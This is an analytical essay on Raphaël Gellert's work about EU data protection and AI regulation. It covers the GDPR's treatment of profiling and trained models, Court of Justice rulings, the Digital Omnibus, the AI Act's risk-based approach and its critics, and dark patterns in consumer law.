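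The joint article also creates a difficulty for Gellert, who grounds the whole of data protection law in information theory. He and Hallinan found no evidence that lawmakers took their concept of information from informatics. The two positions are compatible if lawmakers wrote rules for the computers they knew, without any theory in mind, but then the history of computers explains the rules and information theory adds little.

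### Definitions or scope

Gellert concedes that definitions do not explain all the defects. Machine learning often uses anonymous data, which the GDPR does not cover. It can also harm people as members of a group, while the GDPR protects individuals. He sets these problems of scope aside in the article.

In a 2021 study, Gellert and the legal scholar Maša Galič examined Stratumseind, a nightlife street in Eindhoven. Researchers there tried to make the 250-metre street safer by varying the smell and the colour and intensity of the lighting, according to Privacy First, a Dutch campaign group. To choose the lighting, they used anonymous data to profile the street's atmosphere, meaning people's mood, behaviour and interactions with each other and their surroundings. Galič and Gellert called this "atmospheric profiling", since it targets neither an individual nor a group. They thought it highly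 uncertain whether the project processed personal data, but they still saw risks to a wide range of rights and a need for regulation.

Purtova argued in *The law of everything* (2018) that almost everything is becoming personal data. If she is right, the GDPR would apply in Stratumseind after all. But a visitor would gain little from a copy of the noise readings taken while she was in the street, so wider scope would not remove Gellert's doubts about the safeguards.

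Another objection is that data protection law was always aimed at profiling. Gellert acknowledges that early literature on the law supports this, including the Ware Report, a 1973 American government study. He answers that the profiles people feared in the 1960s and 1970s were dossiers of collected records, and that modern machine learning became prominent only around the end of the 1980s. This is a fair point about technology, but it does not show that the principles fail against the newer kind of profiling. Judging by the publisher's invoices, they still seem to cover much of it.

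### Models as personal data

Veale and colleagues challenged the assumption that a trained model contains no personal data. In a model inversion attack, someone with access to a model and some data about the people in its training set recovers more of the data it was trained on about them. Researchers recovered patients' genetic markers this way from models that set doses of an anticoagulant. Others reconstructed faces from a facial recognition system well enough for skilled workers to pick the person from a line-up with 95 per cent accuracy. A membership inference attack reveals only whether a person was in the training set, but even that can be sensitive, for example if everyone in the set had dementia.

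Under the GDPR, data remain personal if a controller replaces the names with codes and keeps the key separately. Veale and colleagues compare a vulnerable model to the coded data, and the attacker's other dataset to the key. It need not matter that different organisations hold the two, since the Court of Justice accepted in *Breyer* (2016) that the means of identifying someone may be split between several parties. If the model counts as personal data, people could have rights of access, erasure and objection over it.

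If they are right, Gellert draws too sharp a contrast between communicating old knowledge and producing new knowledge, because some models do both. But their argument helps only where a model leaks information about the people whose records trained it. The lender's overfitted model could refuse twice as many reliable minority borrowers without leaking any.

The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Article 29 Working Party, took a similar position in a December 2024 opinion. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities must judge each case individually. A developer can treat a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. In *SRB* (September 2025), the Court of Justice held that coded data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who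 holds them. This makes the analogy less certain for a company that receives a model without any means of identifying people.

### Court rulings and the Digital Omnibus

The Court has strengthened Article 22 since Gellert wrote. In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), a German credit agency calculated scores and left the loan decision to the bank. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Without this ruling, the agency could have escaped Article 22 by leaving the last step to someone else. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court held that a person may demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

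These rulings address part of Gellert's complaint. An applicant can now challenge the score as well as the refusal, and can learn how the agency used her data. But both cases concern what Lehr and Ohm call a running model, and neither gives her any control over how the developers trained it.

Legislators have concentrated on the data. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One amendment would clarify that a company can rely on the contract exception in Article 22 even if a human could have made the decision. Another would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that data would not necessarily count as personal just because somebody could use them to identify a person.

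The member states settled their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They kept the existing definition (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), which the EU's data protection authorities had also opposed changing. But the member states would allow sensitive data to be used to train AI models, with new safeguards, and would clarify the legal ground for training on personal data. Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026) criticised the position for making data easier to use, often at the expense of data protection.

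This dispute is mainly about which data may go into a model, and it does not answer Gellert's question of how to regulate the learning. None of the amendments is law yet. The European Parliament still has to agree its own position. Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the Swedish business confederation, attributes a pause in Parliament's talks to divisions within the EPP, the largest political group.

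## The AI Act article of 2021 and the later work on digital markets

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and called it risk-based, a description that lawyers had long applied to parts of the GDPR. That November, Gellert (2021), in *The role of the risk-based approach in the General data protection Regulation*, asked whether risk plays the same part in both laws. He concluded that they use risk for different purposes but would differ less in practice than their texts suggest. Gorgoni (2021) summarised the argument in *Identity and Citizenship in the Algorithmic Society*, the introduction to the journal issue.

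### Sorting systems and scaling duties

The GDPR leaves much of the risk assessment to the controller, whereas in the AI Act proposal the legislator had already done most of it. The proposal banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments. It classed AI as high-risk if it was part of certain products covered by EU safety law, or if its use was listed in Annex III, which included recruitment and lending. Chatbots and deep fakes only had to be recognisable as such, and the remaining systems were subject only to voluntary codes of conduct.

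The provider, usually the company that develops the system, also has to assess risks, but only if the law classes its system as high-risk. It must then look for foreseeable dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep doing both for as long as the system is in use.

The lender from the earlier example and the supermarket chain that infers illnesses from purchases would probably both need an impact assessment under the GDPR before they started. Under the AI Act, the lender's software is high-risk because credit scoring is on the list. The chain's software isn't on the list, so the duties for high-risk systems don't apply to it, even if its inferences are more intrusive than a credit score.

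According to Gorgoni, Gellert concluded that risk determines whether the AI Act regulates something at all, whereas in the GDPR it determines how intensive compliance must be. He also thought that the GDPR measures risk by the properties of the processing, as a proxy for the danger, while the proposed AI Act measured it by the harm people might suffer. This fits his earlier view that a GDPR assessment measures compliance risk, since a shop can count the receipts it keeps without knowing whom they might harm.

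Gellert then used the proposal's recitals to bring the two ways of measuring risk closer together. Both laws deal with risks to fundamental rights, which people have to judge rather than calculate. He also thought that complying with the proposal would be less rigid than its command-and-control appearance suggested.

Dunn and De Gregorio draw a sharper contrast in *The Ambiguous Risk-Based Approach of the Artificial Intelligence Act*. They describe the GDPR as bottom-up, because controllers assess the risk, and the AI Act as top-down, because the legislator does. They place the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, somewhere between the two. They cite Gellert's book for their account of the GDPR, but they think detailed rules leave providers of high-risk AI very little discretion. In their view, proportionality unites the laws, meaning that burdens should match dangers so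 that innovation and rights are in balance. De Gregorio and Dunn (2022) had made the same comparison in *The European risk-based approaches*.

They are right about who sorts the systems. But Gellert has a point about what happens afterwards, since a provider must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and somebody has to decide what is acceptable. *The European Union's AI Act*, a critical chapter on the final law, criticises many key provisions for delegating regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight.

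### A minimum for every system

Any list of high-risk systems will burden some harmless software if it is long or miss some dangerous software if it is short. Gellert asked which of these mistakes the Commission should prefer, and he found its approach rather "risk friendly". He argued that what counts as high risk changes over time and depends on both the context and how much risk the regulator is willing to accept.

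He pointed out that the EU could have required every AI system to meet "a minimum or essential level" of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers would have met it through quality management, the internal procedures a company uses to check its own work. EU product law often works this way, requiring all toys to be safe, for example, whether or not they are classed as high-risk.

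The suggestion would have brought the AI Act closer to the GDPR, whose minimum duties Gellert had defended in his book. It also returns to the precautionary principle, which he had tentatively proposed as an alternative in 2015. Gorgoni presents minimum duties of this kind as closer to that principle. The Commission's own expert group on AI had recommended the principle as the basis for the law.

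The value of the minimum depends largely on how demanding it would be. Requiring a small firm to test its spam filter for discrimination would cost money and protect almost nobody. A duty to record known faults and answer complaints would be cheap and would give the supermarket's customers something to use.

Dunn and De Gregorio see less need for precaution. They borrow the American legal scholar Adrian Vermeule's distinction between rejecting a technology until it is shown to be safe and choosing precautions by their costs and benefits. They think EU digital law broadly follows the second approach. Católica Law's *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation* (2026), which announces a later article, likewise describes EU digital policy as moving away from the precautionary principle and towards constitutional values such as fundamental rights and democracy. Gellert's description of the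 trend has therefore held up well, whether or not one shares his preference.

### The Act as adopted

The law that the EU adopted in 2024 keeps the structure Gellert analysed but changes several parts of it.

| Subject | Proposal of 2021 | Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition at work | Transparency duties, unless high-risk | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Uses listed in Annex III | High-risk | High-risk, unless the provider shows there is no significant risk |
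| Fundamental rights impact assessment | None | Required of some organisations that use high-risk AI |
| General-purpose models | No separate rules | Duties for all, and more for the most powerful |

The exception for listed uses makes the Act somewhat more like the GDPR. A provider may now conclude that its own system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but it must document that conclusion. The exception never covers systems that profile people, so the lender could not use it. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose or adjust measurements so that their systems fall into a lower risk class. The same concern arises when controllers assess their own risks under the GDPR.

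The fundamental rights impact assessment also resembles the GDPR's data protection impact assessment. Before a bank first uses software to score loan applicants, it must describe how it will use the system, who could be harmed and how, how staff will oversee the software, and what the bank will do if something goes wrong. It can build on its data protection impact assessment where the two overlap. The duty mainly covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to select job applicants normally doesn't have to carry out the assessment.

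Both changes support Gellert's expectation that the two laws would become more similar, though they came from later negotiations and not from his proposed reading of the recitals.

General-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, fitted badly into a scheme that sorted systems by their intended use. The Act now requires their providers to supply technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, among other things. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The law presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 calculations. This threshold uses a property of the model as a proxy for danger, which is how Gellert thought the GDPR measured risk. It does not measure the probability or severity of harm, and it is a rough proxy because a smaller model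 can be just as dangerous.

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Gasiola and colleagues cite Gellert's article among the works supporting the objection that measuring the value of a fundamental right may be contradictory. They think measurement and fundamental rights can be reconciled if the assessor puts severity first. If probability and severity are each scored from 1 to 4 and then multiplied, an almost certain nuisance (4 × 1) gets the same score as an unlikely but devastating injustice (1 × 4). Starting with severity would rank the injustice higher. This improves the ranking, but someone still has to decide that wrongly losing a benefit has a severity of 4. The three researchers accept that the choice of method is political.

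The Act's duties start in stages. Those for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and under the adopted text most of the high-risk duties were to follow in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, as part of the Digital Omnibus, to postpone the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the latest for the uses in Annex III, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In August 2026, Gasiola and colleagues still wrote of the Act's full application as a future event. Even on the original timetable, providers would have had only a few months' experience with the high-risk duties by the end of 2026, so there is little evidence from practice to test Gellert's prediction about compliance.

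### Critics who want more risk analysis, and critics who want more rights

Ebers (2024) argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that risk is the right basis for regulating AI but that the Act departs from it. The paper acknowledges support from CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies. Ebers objects that lawmakers chose the risk classes through political compromise, with little evidence of actual harm, and did not weigh the benefits of AI separately. A tool that finds duplicate records can fall under Annex III merely because of the sector that uses it, and its provider must then justify an exemption. An AI system in health care that does not count as a medical device may escape almost all duties even though it could injure patients.

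Gellert would probably agree with much of this, since he too thought that the high-risk class reflected the regulator's appetite for risk. They differ on the remedy. Ebers wants the Commission to use its guidelines and its power to amend Annex III to match the duties more closely to proven risks and to benefits. Gellert was more worried about the systems left out, and minimum duties for all AI would deal with the health care example however it was classified.

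Ebers also accepts that violations of fundamental rights are hard to rank by seriousness, which makes the demand for evidence harder to meet. Evidence can show how often a recruitment tool wrongly rejects women, but not how many wrongful rejections are acceptable. The complaint about benefits is also only partly fair. As Gasiola and colleagues point out, the Act allows emotion recognition at work for medical purposes, so lawmakers did weigh a benefit there.

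Leufer and Hidvegi (2024), in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, criticise the Act from the other side, arguing that it moves away from the rights-based approach of laws such as the GDPR and that this undermines its protection of human rights. Both have worked for Access Now, a digital rights organisation that had campaigned on this point in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* before the Act was proposed.

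They share Gellert's concern about protection, but he sees the GDPR as a mixture of both approaches. In practice he is closer to them, since a minimum level of protection for every AI system would meet part of their objection. The supermarket example supports their view, because the customers gain almost nothing from the AI Act and have to rely on the GDPR.

The adopted Act added some individual rights. Anyone may complain to an authority about a breach, and a person may demand an explanation when a decision based on most of the listed kinds of high-risk AI significantly affects them. The right to an explanation goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect, because the decision need not be fully automated. But it still depends on how the system is classified, a kind of dependence that Leufer and Hidvegi object to.

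### Data sharing and dark patterns

Gellert also wrote a paper with Inge Graef, a competition law scholar at Tilburg, on the Commission's November 2020 proposal for a Data Governance Act. The Act, adopted in 2022, is meant to make more data available. It sets conditions for reusing sensitive data held by public bodies, regulates intermediaries that connect people who have data with people who want them, and lets organisations register to collect data that others donate for the public good. It covers both personal and non-personal data, but data protection law overrides it in any conflict. Applying the Act therefore still requires deciding which data are personal, a distinction Gellert had already called unworkable in his Zagreb talk.

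AI regulation no longer appears to be one of his main subjects. His Radboud University profile does not mention AI, but lists unfair online commercial practices and dark patterns. He studies these partly through empirical work with other disciplines and partly through theory, including how law operates and how people's sense of themselves as subjects is changing.

Empirical work is useful here because a lawyer cannot tell from a screenshot how many people an interface misleads. In *Leveraging interdisciplinary methods for evidence collection in enforcement*, Gunawan, Gray and colleagues (2025) describe dark patterns as a joint problem for law, psychology and human-computer interaction, and report a growing number of enforcement actions and fines.

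Suppose a shop's app offers a paid membership with a large "Continue" button and only a small grey link to decline. The Digital Services Act prohibits such designs on online platforms, but its ban does not apply where consumer law or the GDPR already covers the practice. The main rules therefore often come from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which prohibits a practice that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to make the average consumer take a decision she would not otherwise have taken.

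The AI Act borrows some of this language. It bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, but only if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. If the shop used AI to choose the moment when each customer was most likely to press the button, an unwanted membership costing a few euros a month would probably not count as significant harm, though consumer law could still prohibit the practice.
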